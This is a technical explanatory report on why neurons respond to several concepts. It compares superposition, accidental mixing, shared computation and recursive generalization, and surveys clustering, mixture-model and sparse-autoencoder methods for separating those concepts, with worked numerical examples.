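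1. Each direction starts with random entries on all m units. The pull towards length 1 acts on each entry in proportion to its size, while the penalty is the same for all of them. Leaving out a constant factor, entries larger than λ/(1 − |wᵢ|²) grow and smaller ones shrink. If a direction has the entries 0.6 and 0.4 and λ is 0.24, the threshold is 0.24/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5, so the larger entry grows and the smaller one shrinks.
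2. As the direction's length approaches 1, the threshold rises and removes larger and larger entries, until the feature has only one unit left.
3. Sometimes two features have their largest entries on the same unit. If the entries have the same sign, the ReLU part pushes both towards zero, and at least one of the features loses the unit. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the interference, as it does for opposite pairs in the storage model, and nothing pushes the features apart. The unit ends up positive for one feature and negative for the other.

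In a network with n features and m hidden units, two features have their largest entries on the same unit with probability 1/m, and those entries have opposite signs half the time. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, so the researchers expected about n²/(4m) mixed units. They trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 hidden units, and the counts followed this formula fairly closely. The formula gives 64 mixed units for the narrowest network and 4 for the widest, which has 16 units for every feature. Getting the expected number below one would take more than 16,000 units.

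The researchers suggest a remedy that would take less compute, but they did not test it. One could duplicate a mixed unit, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and train for a few more steps. Each copy might then take over one of the two features.

The main weakness of the experiment is that no two features are ever active together. If they were, a positive and a negative feature on the same unit would cancel, and separating them would reduce the loss. A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* predicted that the mixing would then fall a lot, possibly to zero. The researchers replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that someone should test the prediction. The penalty on activations is also uncommon in modern training, although Lecomte and colleagues later found that noise in the units can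 produce the same kind of mixing. Accidents can cause mixed units, but these experiments don't show how many of the mixed neurons in a large model began that way.

### One neuron, many functions

A layer has to compute new features as well as store old ones, and this computation can make a neuron respond to several features even when every input feature has its own dimension. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard example, the universal AND task. The input is a list of on/off values, only a few of which are on at once. For every pair of values, a later layer must be able to read off whether both are on. With 1,000 values, giving each pair its own neuron would take 499,500 neurons.

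In Hänni and colleagues' construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs, with a weight of 1 for each and a bias of −1. Its activation is therefore

ReLU(number of active inputs in the subset − 1)

The neuron's activation is 0 when only one of its inputs is on and 1 when two are. The readout computes whether inputs A and B are both on by averaging the activations of all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

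Suppose the layer has 20,000 neurons, and each reads any given input with probability 1/20. About 50 neurons then read both inputs in a given pair. If only inputs A, B and C are on, the averages are as follows.

| Pair | Correct answer | Expected average |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, both on | 1 | 1.05 |
| A and D, only A on | 0 | 0.10 |
| D and E, both off | 0 | 0.007 |

The errors come from neurons that also happen to receive another active input. Connecting each neuron to fewer inputs reduces the errors, but the layer then needs more neurons so that every average still includes enough of them.

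Each neuron in this example receives about 50 inputs and so responds to about 1,225 pairs of them, most of which have nothing in common. Its top inputs would look unrelated to a researcher, even though the neuron follows a simple rule. The layer as a whole computes about 25 times as many functions as it has neurons, which is called computation in superposition.

Adler and Shavit studied a harder version, in which the network has to compute a particular list of m′ ANDs and pass the results on. Their construction needs on the order of √m′ × log m′ neurons, and they proved that no design can use far fewer. The proof relies on there being so many possible lists of pairs that specifying one takes roughly m′ × log m′ bits, which the weights have to contain. Two connected layers of n neurons have only n² weights between them, so n must be at least √m′, up to logarithmic factors.

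If few of the results are active at once, the width needed to store them grows only as log m′. For a million ANDs, √m′ is 1,000 and log₂ m′ is about 20, before constant factors. The universal AND layer avoids the counting bound because it always computes the AND of every pair, and the readout selects which pairs to use.

### Does training find such solutions?

Both constructions were designed by hand, and training may produce something different. For example, *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in a toy network for the universal AND task, whereas each neuron in Hänni and colleagues' construction receives only a small part of the input.

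Most of the argument has been about another toy network, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has 50 ReLU neurons and must compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. The obvious solution is to compute 50 of them perfectly and ignore the rest. When an ignored feature is active, its value lies anywhere between −1 and 1, so the mean squared error is 1/6, or 0.1667. The average over all 100 features is then 0.0833. The trained network had a lower error, so it seemed to be computing more than 50 functions.

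Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. Braun and colleagues had placed the 100 features along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional stream, and a residual connection copied the stream straight to the output. Random directions are only approximately at right angles, so the copy leaked a little of each feature into the outputs of the others. The neurons could reduce the loss by cancelling the leakage. Mathematically, they were learning to produce

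ReLU(x) + Mx

where x is the list of feature values and the matrix M describes the correction for the leakage.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat a loss of 0.0833 on sparse inputs. A network first trained with the leakage returned to that loss as soon as they continued training it without the leakage. With random matrices for M, the advantage grew as the mixing got stronger, until the standard deviation of the entries reached about 0.03. The neurons mostly read from and wrote to the roughly 50 directions that M affected most. The "(probably)" in the title is fair, since weights derived from M alone beat 0.0833 but did not match the trained network.

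A later version of the network does seem to compute in superposition. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, which also removed the leakage. When trained with the usual squared error, the network still computed half the features and ignored the rest. They then replaced the square of each error with its fourth power.

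Raising the power gives large errors more weight relative to small ones. Suppose a network can either ignore one of two features, with errors of 1 and 0, or share between them, with an error of 0.8 on each. The squared errors add up to 1 for ignoring and 1.28 for sharing, so ignoring a feature gives the lower total. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, so sharing gives the lower total.

With the fourth power, the network learned all 100 features about equally well. Its loss was about 28 times lower than the loss of a solution that ignores half of them. Other powers above 2, including 2.5, spread the error just as evenly.

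Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also explained how the network works. Each feature has a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that respond when the feature is positive. Each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. The output weights closely approximate a pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes nearest to undoing them. To test the codewords, the researchers placed the activations from one feature on the neurons of another feature's codeword of the same length. In every case, the second feature's output was the strongest.

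A simplified network with the same codewords but only three adjustable numbers had 1.13 times the loss of the trained one. Randomly generated codewords worked about as well once the researchers had reduced the overlaps between them. So it hardly matters in this network which features share a neuron, as long as no two features share too many neurons. Because of the sharing, the network underestimates active features. Its outputs for them are about 81% of the correct value, which limits the interference in the outputs of inactive ones.

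This mixing comes from a shortage of nonlinearities, since the network has to compute 100 ReLUs with only 50 neurons. A shortage of storage cannot explain it. In a second version, the researchers again spread the 100 features over a 1,000-dimensional stream, which has ten dimensions per feature, and the neurons learned the same kind of code.

It is much less clear that language models do this. They are usually trained to predict the next token, not to minimize a fourth-power error, and nobody has shown that this objective rewards sharing in the same way. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical well-trained transformer uses something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its neurons. She expects that having it in both places would cause too much interference, and that the benefit would probably not justify correcting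 the errors. However, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, in a separate paper cited in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), disturbed the activations of large language models and found signs that the models correct errors in specific features. If this result holds up, it weakens one of Linsefors's reasons, but error correction alone would not show that neurons compute many functions at once.

### Growth from one concept to the next

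In all the explanations so far, a mixed neuron's concepts are unrelated. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the AI company Goodfire, thinks they are usually related. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that most apparent mixing comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends from its original concept to an adjacent one as it learns, and from there to another, the way a branch grows smaller branches.

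His example from a language model is a neuron that first detected "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese press summary of the essay, gives a visual example in which a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers also comes to respond to other yellow things, round things, dogs in fields of flowers and eventually broccoli.

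Cammarata also rejects the evidence that he and his co-authors presented in 2020. According to Gao, he now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 detects V shapes. The pointed face of a fox, flames, the front of a car and the spreading jets of a fireboat all raise its activation, while round faces, balls and wheels lower it. InceptionV1's training images include many cats and dogs, so the original feature visualization could pick up whiskers and fur that had little to do with what the neuron mainly detects. Cammarata's team constrained the search to activate the neuron more as real images do, and looked for the inputs that suppress it most.

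This weakens the case for treating the synthetic images as strong evidence. Every part of such an image may help raise the activation without being a separate concept. The fireboat is a useful example because nobody who thought the neuron detected cats and cars would have predicted it. A more demanding test would change the outline but keep the object the same, to see whether a round-faced cat lowers the activation.

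The second case is the circuit that gave superposition its name, in which a car detector feeds a combination of apparent dog neurons. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron responds to that combination. According to Gao, the team behind the new analysis traced the signals through the circuit and ablated parts of it. They concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, such as cars seen from the front and dogs looking at the photographer. The synthetic images showed dogs because dogs were far more common than cars in the training data.

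Cammarata adds that this was the only such circuit he and Olah found, and that he knows of no other published example. If he is right, the field lost its best-known example of superposition in a real image model. This does not affect the mathematics of the toy models, which describes what can happen and under which conditions.

### Retraining InceptionV1

The last layer of InceptionV1 was a problem for this view, because researchers could interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata blames the architecture and says that weak interpretability tools made the layer look even less interpretable. He retrained the network with architectural improvements that other researchers had later designed to help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. He now judges 99–100% of the last layer's neurons to be easily interpretable.

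He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts. For example, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while the larger networks had separate neurons for specific kinds. When he retrained the original architecture, the deep layers were still messy, but the least legible neurons he could find had spread to cover reasonable, neighbouring concepts.

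The size comparison is directly relevant to the storage explanation, which predicts that a network with too few neurons will combine unrelated features. Gao describes a more extreme test, in which Cammarata reduced one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. The layer had no residual connection to carry information around it. All ten neurons were interpretable. One replaced ten curve detectors for different angles, and two others detected many kinds of circle.

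That result is less decisive than it looks, because the storage toy model gives little reason to expect superposition in such an early layer. In the model, only sparse features share dimensions, and curves and circles are common in photographs. The versions of the whole network are a better test, because its last layer represents objects that are absent from most images. But a small network could have dropped some rare features altogether, and someone who inspected only its neurons would not notice.

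Cammarata calls the text "an informal research essay and working hypothesis". Others can repeat the experiments with retrained networks and browse one of the networks online. Whether a neuron is interpretable is a matter of judgement, and Cammarata says his figures for language models depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. Recursive generalization is the most speculative part of the essay. A chain of plausible steps can connect almost any two concepts, so finding one afterwards proves little. The idea is testable only if it requires the intermediate concepts to appear during training, in the right order.

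Critics have mostly attacked the essay's optimism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes several of them from an MIT Technology Review article. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and says it makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Both objections could be correct even if neurons grow as Cammarata describes. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion paper, and *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a critical reply, both measure finished language models, so neither settles how the neurons came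 to respond as they do.

### Telling the causes apart

A neuron that responds to inputs with little in common may still have a single effect on the model's output, so one should check its effect before looking for a cause of mixing. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds both to a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to one about the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely.

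If the outputs differ too, how the neuron developed during training is more informative than its final state. The explanations lead to different predictions about copies of the network saved during training and about a wider version of the network.

| Cause | In the saved copies | In a wider layer |
|---|---|---|
| Too few dimensions | An unrelated concept joins without intermediate steps | The concepts separate once there is room |
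| Accident | The neuron already leads for both concepts near the start | Mixing becomes rarer, but only in proportion to the width |
| Shared computation | The neuron joins the codes of several unrelated features | The functions separate once there are enough neurons |
| Growth | Concepts join one at a time, each next to an earlier one | The neuron's broad concept divides into narrower ones |

Retraining a network from different random weights may not distinguish accident from superposition. Accident should produce different pairs of concepts in each run, and superposition could too, because there are often many almost equally good ways to pack the same features. Only growth predicts that the concepts in a neuron will be neighbours in every run.

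Examining a single neuron is not enough to tell whether it responds to several features because of shared computation or a shortage of storage. If the layer's input already keeps the features separate and the neurons still respond to several of them, as in the 1,000-dimensional version of the ReLU network, a shortage of storage is not the cause. Swapping codewords then shows whether a feature's identity depends on the whole set of neurons.

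If recursive generalization explains the "do it yourself" neuron, then in some copy of the network saved during training, the neuron should respond to "diy" but not yet to the full phrase. If the neuron responded to the phrase first, or favoured both from the beginning, the explanation would be wrong for that neuron, however sensible the chain looks afterwards.

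## The mixture-model view: treating responses as groups

Unlike the additive model, which sums the contributions of all the features present, a mixture model assigns each input to a single group, whose activations vary randomly around a typical value. For a layer with activation vector h, the mixture model is

p(h) = Σₖ πₖ N(μₖ, Σₖ)

Here p(h) is the probability density of h, and πₖ is the share of inputs that belong to group k. N(μₖ, Σₖ) is a normal distribution centred on the group's mean μₖ, and the covariance matrix Σₖ describes how far the group spreads in each direction. The sum in the formula adds up the probabilities of alternatives, not contributions to the activation.

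### One neuron, two groups

For a single neuron, each group can be described by just a weight, a mean and a standard deviation. Suppose 70% of the inputs that excite a neuron contain concept A and produce activations around 2, while the other 30% contain concept B and produce activations around 4. Both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5.

We can use Bayes' rule to work out which group an activation of 3.5 came from, multiplying each group's weight by its density at 3.5. The value is three standard deviations from A's mean and one from B's. If we leave out a factor that both groups share, the products are 0.7 × e^(−4.5) = 0.0078 for A and 0.3 × e^(−0.5) = 0.182 for B. The probability that the activation came from B is therefore 0.182/(0.182 + 0.0078), or about 0.96.

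| Activation | Standard deviations from A's mean | Standard deviations from B's mean | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 3.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | over 0.999 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | over 0.999 |

An activation of 3 is equally far from both means, so it tells us nothing new and the probability of B stays at 0.3.

The last row shows where the model fails. If an input contains both concepts and their effects add, the neuron's activation is 2 + 4 = 6. This value is unlikely under either group, but the probabilities have to add up to 1, so Bayes' rule assigns the input to B with near certainty. The only sign of the problem is the low density, which is about 3,000 times lower at 6 than at B's mean. We could add a third group for inputs with both concepts, but ten concepts that can occur in any combination would need 1,024 groups, while the additive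 model needs only ten directions.

Under the additive model, an activation of 4 in a single neuron could come from B, or from A at twice its usual strength, and we could tell which only by looking at the other neurons in the layer. The mixture model gives an answer from one neuron because it assumes that each concept has a typical activation.

### Do concepts keep to their own ranges?

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. They used texts with known classes, such as news articles about world affairs, sport, business or science, and compared each unit's activations across the classes. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the hidden state in the second-to-last layer, not the MLP neurons discussed so far. Within each class, most units' activations were roughly normally distributed.

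The paper's abstract describes the overlap between classes as minimal, but the detailed figures vary widely. The table gives the share of class pairs whose activations overlap by less than 25% or by more than 75%.

| Model | Texts | Overlap below 25% | Overlap above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Encyclopedia topics (14 classes) | 86% | 4% |
| BERT | Emotions | 56% | 12% |
| GPT-2 | Encyclopedia topics | 67% | 9% |
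| GPT-2 | Emotions | 22% | 26% |
| Llama | Encyclopedia topics | 27% | 24% |
| Llama | Emotions | 4% | 42% |

The researchers fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 but used Llama without training it for these tasks. Training a model to tell classes apart favors separating them in its last layers, so the clean ranges in BERT may come partly from the fine-tuning. In early layers of GPT-2, the classes overlapped heavily.

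Haider and colleagues then erased a concept by setting a neuron to zero only when its activation fell within 2.5 standard deviations of the concept's mean. In the two-group example, this range runs from 0.75 to 3.25 for A. Erasing A this way would also remove about 7% of B's activations, while ablating the whole neuron would remove all of them.

In GPT-2, on the encyclopedia topics, ablating whole units lowered accuracy by 81 percentage points on the target class and 15 on the other classes. Ablating only ranges lowered it by 78 and 1.5 points. In Llama, on the news articles, both methods lowered accuracy on the target class by about 93 points. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 66 points with whole units and 48 with ranges, so the more precise method still did a lot of damage. Ablating ranges did much less harm to Llama's general language ability than ablating whole units. Perplexity,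 a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 7.0 to 8.0 with ranges and to 12.8 with whole units.

The similar damage to the target class is expected, because the range covers almost 99% of that class's activations if they are normally distributed. The damage to the other classes is more informative, and it depends on how much their ranges overlap with the target's.

These results do not favour the mixture model over the additive one. Suppose that "business" adds 2 to a unit's activation and hundreds of other features each add or subtract a little. Business articles will form a bell curve centred two points higher than the curve for other articles, as a mixture model would also predict. The two models differ on articles that are about both business and science, but each article in the dataset has only one label. For one Llama unit, the science articles near the top of the range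 were partly about business, including one about subscription plans for Wi-Fi. This hints at addition, but only weakly, because the researchers chose a few examples and had a language model pick out the themes.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) replaced the overlap percentages with a separability score. The score is 0 if a unit's activations have the same distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions never overlap. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, the average score across units was between 0.31 and 0.41 on five datasets. The two groups in the worked example would score about 0.96 if they were equally common. Two equally common groups with a score of 0.35 would have means slightly less than one standard deviation apart. Some units separated the concepts clearly, but the typical unit did not.

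Fereidouni and colleagues also proposed a gentler way to erase a concept. They treat all concepts as equally likely in advance, calculate the probability that an activation came from the target concept, and reduce the activation by that proportion. In the worked example, erasing B would reduce an activation of 3.5 to 0.06, because that activation almost certainly came from B. It would reduce an activation of 3 only to 1.5. This method raised perplexity less than the other erasure methods they compared.

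In *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) dispute the idea that the categories a neuron responds to occupy separate activation ranges. They report that the categories overlap along the neuron's activation range, and that inputs become more alike at high activations. They interpret the top of the range as the intersection of several categories inherited from neurons in the previous layer. This is closer to the activation of 6 in the example, where two contributions add up, than to a separate group with a high mean.

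### Sorting the inputs that excite a neuron

If the activation ranges for different concepts overlap, a neuron's activation alone is not enough to separate them. Most grouping methods therefore collect the inputs that excite the neuron most and sort them using information beyond its activation. Nguyen and colleagues used such a procedure to produce their pictures of the grocery store neuron.

In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) turned the groups into directions. They worked with a late 2,048-channel layer of the image classifier Inception V3. Each channel applies the same detector at every position in an image, and they treated each channel as a neuron. Their method has four steps.

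1. Take the 100 images that activate the neuron most, and describe each by the layer's 2,048 activations, averaged over all positions in the image.
2. Repeatedly merge the closest images or groups until the remaining groups are further apart than a chosen threshold. This gives the number of groups.
3. Sort the images again into that number of groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest group centre and then moves the centres. Remove outliers and drop groups with fewer than five images.
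4. Average the activation vectors in each remaining group and scale the result to length 1. This is the group's concept vector.

One neuron responded to apples, sports scenes and a few net-like patterns. The method produced one vector for apples and another for sports, and dropped the nets because too few images were left. The images synthesised to match these vectors looked more like apples or playing fields than the image for the neuron itself did. In a small test, all eight participants could tell which image did not belong with the others.

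What counts as a separate concept depends on the threshold. The method split another neuron's underwater images into scuba divers and general scenes such as coral, but a higher threshold merged the two groups. O'Mahony and colleagues present this as a way to choose the level of detail, which is reasonable, but it means the method can't determine how many concepts a neuron has. The groups also depend on which images are available. A concept that is rare in the dataset may account for fewer than five of the top 100 images, however strongly the neuron responds to it.

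Averaging creates a less obvious problem, because the concept vector includes everything that the images in a group share, whether or not it affects the neuron. If most of the apples lie on grass, the vector for apples will partly represent grass.

### Following the connections

Sorting images by what makes the neuron respond can reduce this problem. Suppose a neuron receives input from three units in the previous layer, which detect dogs, mazes and aeroplanes. Its weights are 1 for dogs, 1 for mazes and 0 for aeroplanes. Each unit's contribution to the neuron is its activation multiplied by its weight.

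| Image | Activations (dog, maze, aeroplane) | Contributions to the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, aeroplane behind | (2, 0, 5) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Dog | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Maze, aeroplane behind | (0, 2, 5) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Maze | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |

The activations for the two dog images are 5 apart, while those for the dog and maze images with aeroplanes in the background are only 2.8 apart. A clustering algorithm that uses activations would therefore group the two aeroplane images together. The contributions, however, are identical for the two dog images, and also for the two maze images.

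Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, applied this idea to three sizes of the image classifier ResNet. They assumed that each concept reaches a neuron through its own circuit, a set of connected units in earlier layers. For each of the 100 images that excited a neuron most, they calculated the contribution of every unit in the layer below by multiplying the unit's activation by how much a small change in it would change the neuron. They then used k-means to sort the images into two groups by these contributions. Each group's centre defines a "virtual neuron", and a new image belongs to the virtual neuron with the nearest centre.

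The method separated dogs from mazes in one neuron and lipstick from boars in another. To check the groups more widely, the researchers cropped each image to the part that mattered to the neuron and compared the crops using CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Sorting by contributions gave more coherent groups than sorting by activations. For example, the activation vectors for a neuron that responded to vegetation on the horizon varied with whether the picture contained boats or aeroplanes, although these had little to do with the neuron's response.

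K-means always returns as many groups as the user requests, so PURE splits even a neuron that encodes only one concept. Tests with three, four and five groups showed the same advantage over clustering by activations, but they did not show which number was right. The evaluation also uses CLIP's similarity measure as a substitute for human judgement, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

The same multiplication works for language models. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) multiplies the input to an MLP neuron by the neuron's weights, element by element, then merges examples into groups until the groups are further apart than a fixed threshold. *NeuronScope* (2026) instead divides the texts that activate a neuron into short segments and groups the segments by meaning. For one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, this produced several well-separated groups. Grouping by meaning makes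 the result easier to describe, but it doesn't use the weights, so it can separate texts that activate the neuron for the same reason.

### From groups back to sums

A virtual neuron in PURE is a label for an input and has no weights of its own. Each input gets only one label, so an image of a dog in a maze has to go to one virtual neuron or the other. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by using the groups to divide the neuron's weights.

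DUNE starts with contributions but finds the groups with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense clusters and leaves out scattered points, so the data determine the number of groups. DUNE then creates a subunit for each group and assigns each of the neuron's incoming weights to the subunits. If a unit in the previous layer contributes much more to one group than to the others, that group's subunit gets the whole weight. If several groups clearly share the contribution, their subunits split the weight, and if no group stands out, all the subunits get equal parts.

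In the dog-and-maze example, one subunit would get the weight from the dog detector and the other the weight from the maze detector. A dog in a maze, with upstream activations of 2 and 2, would give each subunit an activation of 2. The total is 4, which is what the original neuron receives before its nonlinearity. DUNE therefore uses a mixture model to find the concepts but an additive model to represent them, so an input can contain both concepts.

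Because the parts always add up to the original, replacing a neuron with its subunits does not change the network's output. Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with methods that only approximate the activations, including sparse autoencoders, and found that DUNE's subunits were about as coherent or more so. The exact total does not show that the split is right, because dividing the weights at random would also preserve it. If the units in the previous layer are mixed, the subunits will inherit some of that mixing. For example, a unit that responds to both dogs and mazes would contribute to both groups, so DUNE would divide its weight between them and both subunits would respond to both concepts.

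### A score for mixing

Grouping can also measure how mixed a neuron is. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, take the image crops that excite a neuron most and convert each into a vector with a separate model such as CLIP. They sort the vectors into two groups, add up the vectors in each group and calculate

polysemanticity = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two totals

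The score is 0 if the two groups point the same way, 0.5 if they are 60 degrees apart, and 1 if they are at a right angle.

The researchers tested whether scores of this kind match human judgement by asking more than 218 people, recruited online, to judge sets of examples. Their measures correlated with the participants' answers at above 0.74. By the polysemanticity score, neurons in the narrow ResNet18 were more mixed than those in wider versions, as expected if a shortage of neurons causes mixing. Neurons in vision transformers also tended to be more mixed than those in ResNets.

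The score always compares two groups, so a neuron with two concepts and a neuron with five can score the same. More seriously, it measures how far apart CLIP places the images, not how differently the network uses them. One ResNet50 has a detector for a mop-like texture, which it uses to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a coat of white cords. CLIP could easily place dogs and mops far apart even though the neuron detects one texture. If Cammarata is right that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, that neuron would probably score high for the same reason. The participants saw the same kind of examples, so the score's agreement with their judgements doesn't rule out this mistake.

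The opposite mistake is also possible. The SemanticLens paper points out that the stripes of a zebra and those of a striped fish are similar in meaning but may have different functions in a network that has to distinguish the two animals.

### Regions made by the network itself

Grouping also works on a whole layer, where each group is a region of activation space. Black and colleagues' polytope lens derives these regions from the network's nonlinearities. Each ReLU neuron divides its input space in two and is active on one side of the boundary and inactive on the other. The boundaries of all the neurons cut the space into many flat-sided regions called polytopes. A list of ones and zeros identifies each polytope by recording which neurons are active.

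In the three-neuron MLP layer from the start of the report, the stream (3, 1) turns on neurons 1 and 3, so its code is 1, 0, 1. Doubling the stream to (6, 2) does not change the code. Shrinking it to (0.9, 0.3) turns neuron 3 off and changes the code to 1, 0, 0, although the direction stays the same. Within a polytope, the layer only multiplies its input by fixed numbers and adds constants. When the input crosses a boundary, those numbers change, so the same direction can have a different effect at a different length.

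Black and colleagues expected small regions of activation space to have a single meaning even when directions were mixed. They used HDBSCAN to group activations in InceptionV1 and GPT-2 and found that most groups had one meaning, such as a type of animal, DNA sequences or an emotional state. Grouping the on-off codes instead of the activations also worked. But the directions they found with non-negative matrix factorization were largely monosemantic too, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer regions to well-chosen directions.

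They also predicted that boundaries would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. This was true in the trained network but not in an untrained one. The difference was small, though it was greater in later layers. Third, they predicted that as they scaled an activation vector up or down, the network's answer would change where boundaries were dense. This was only partly correct. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the original vector and zero, but the answer also changed at large lengths, where there were few boundaries.

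The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, which makes the approach difficult in practice. Nearby polytopes usually transform their inputs in similar ways, so they can be grouped, but this again requires choosing how similar the members of a group must be. Black and colleagues said they were not sure that the approach's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### Regions learned from activations

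Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, learn the regions from data with a mixture of factor analysers. This is the mixture formula with a restriction on the covariances. A full covariance matrix for a layer with thousands of dimensions would have millions of entries, and each group would need its own. A factor analyser allows a group to vary mainly along a few directions, plus some independent noise in each coordinate:

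activation vector = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

The vector μₖ is the centre of region k. The columns of Wₖ are the region's main directions of variation, and z gives the input's position along them. Shafran and colleagues used ten directions per region.

The researchers collected 100 million residual-stream activations from layers of each of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They ran k-means on a sample to get the starting centres, then trained the centres, directions and weights to make the observed activations as probable as possible. To analyse a new activation, they use Bayes' rule to find the region that probably produced it, then calculate its position within that region.

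One region in Llama covers fictional genres. Moving an activation towards the region's centre makes words such as "thriller", "sitcom" and "fantasy" more likely. Within the region, one direction favours "fantasy" and "adventure", another "television" and "series", and a third "detective" and "spy". Another region covers the word "National", with directions for sports leagues and for committees. The method therefore assigns an activation to one region and represents it within that region as a sum of directions. The data determine the ten-dimensional space that these directions span, but not the directions themselves, because rotating them within that space gives an equally good model. The 45-degree example had the same problem.

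The number of regions is a choice of resolution, much like O'Mahony and colleagues' threshold, and a region is not necessarily a concept. Shafran and colleagues trained versions with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions. With more regions, a larger share were narrow and tied to a specific word or pattern, especially in Gemma. In the 8,000-region versions, 61% of the sampled regions shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. For example, separate regions for happiness and surprise belong to a larger neighbourhood of emotions.

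The regions are useful for steering (changing activations to influence what a model writes). In most settings, moving activations towards a region's centre produced text that matched the intended concept better than adding a direction from a sparse autoencoder did. On Gemma, the median score roughly doubled. Instructing the model in the prompt to discuss the concept worked better than either method.

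It is less clear how much of the method's success comes from grouping. Shafran and colleagues tested whether they could find and change specific information inside a model, such as a place's continent, country or language, or the position of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. On the continent task in Gemma, the mixture scored 86%, compared with 72% for a sparse autoencoder. The comparison favours the mixture because the researchers trained it on the benchmark's training data, whereas the autoencoder was general-purpose.

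A single factor analyser with no groups did as well as the mixture on the facts about places. On the multiple-choice task in Gemma, it scored 35%, compared with 80% for the mixture. Using only the centres of the regions, without the directions inside them, gave 39%, so grouping helped on this task only when combined with sums of directions.

The mixture also has trouble with activations unlike those in its training data. It assigns them to the nearest region even if none fits, as Bayes' rule assigned the activation of 6 to concept B. Even on ordinary Wikipedia text, a sparse autoencoder rebuilt activations more accurately than the mixture in eight of twelve comparisons. An autoencoder can combine a different set of directions for every input, while the mixture is mostly limited to the chosen region's ten.

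## How sparse autoencoders separate concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that applies the additive model to a layer whose features are not known in advance. It rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each element of the dictionary is called a latent, and its value is zero for most inputs. Researchers hope that each latent responds to a single concept, even where the neurons respond to several.

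In the notation of *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the method has four steps.

1. Run the model on a large collection of text and record the activation vector x of one layer at every token.
2. Encode each vector as a list of latent values, f = φ(Wₑx + bₑ). Row i of the matrix Wₑ is the direction along which latent i reads the vector, bₑ holds one constant per latent, and φ is a nonlinearity such as the ReLU.
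3. Decode the list into an approximation of the original vector, x̂ = W_d f + b_d. Column i of W_d is the direction that latent i adds, and b_d is a constant vector.
4. Adjust the matrices and constants to reduce the loss, and repeat with more activations:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × penalty(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The penalty increases the loss when latents are active, and λ sets how much error to accept in exchange for a sparser list. The earliest SAEs for language models used an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent values. Doubling the length of a direction and halving its latent's value would halve that latent's penalty without changing the reconstruction or making the list sparser. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* by fixing the length of every direction at 1.

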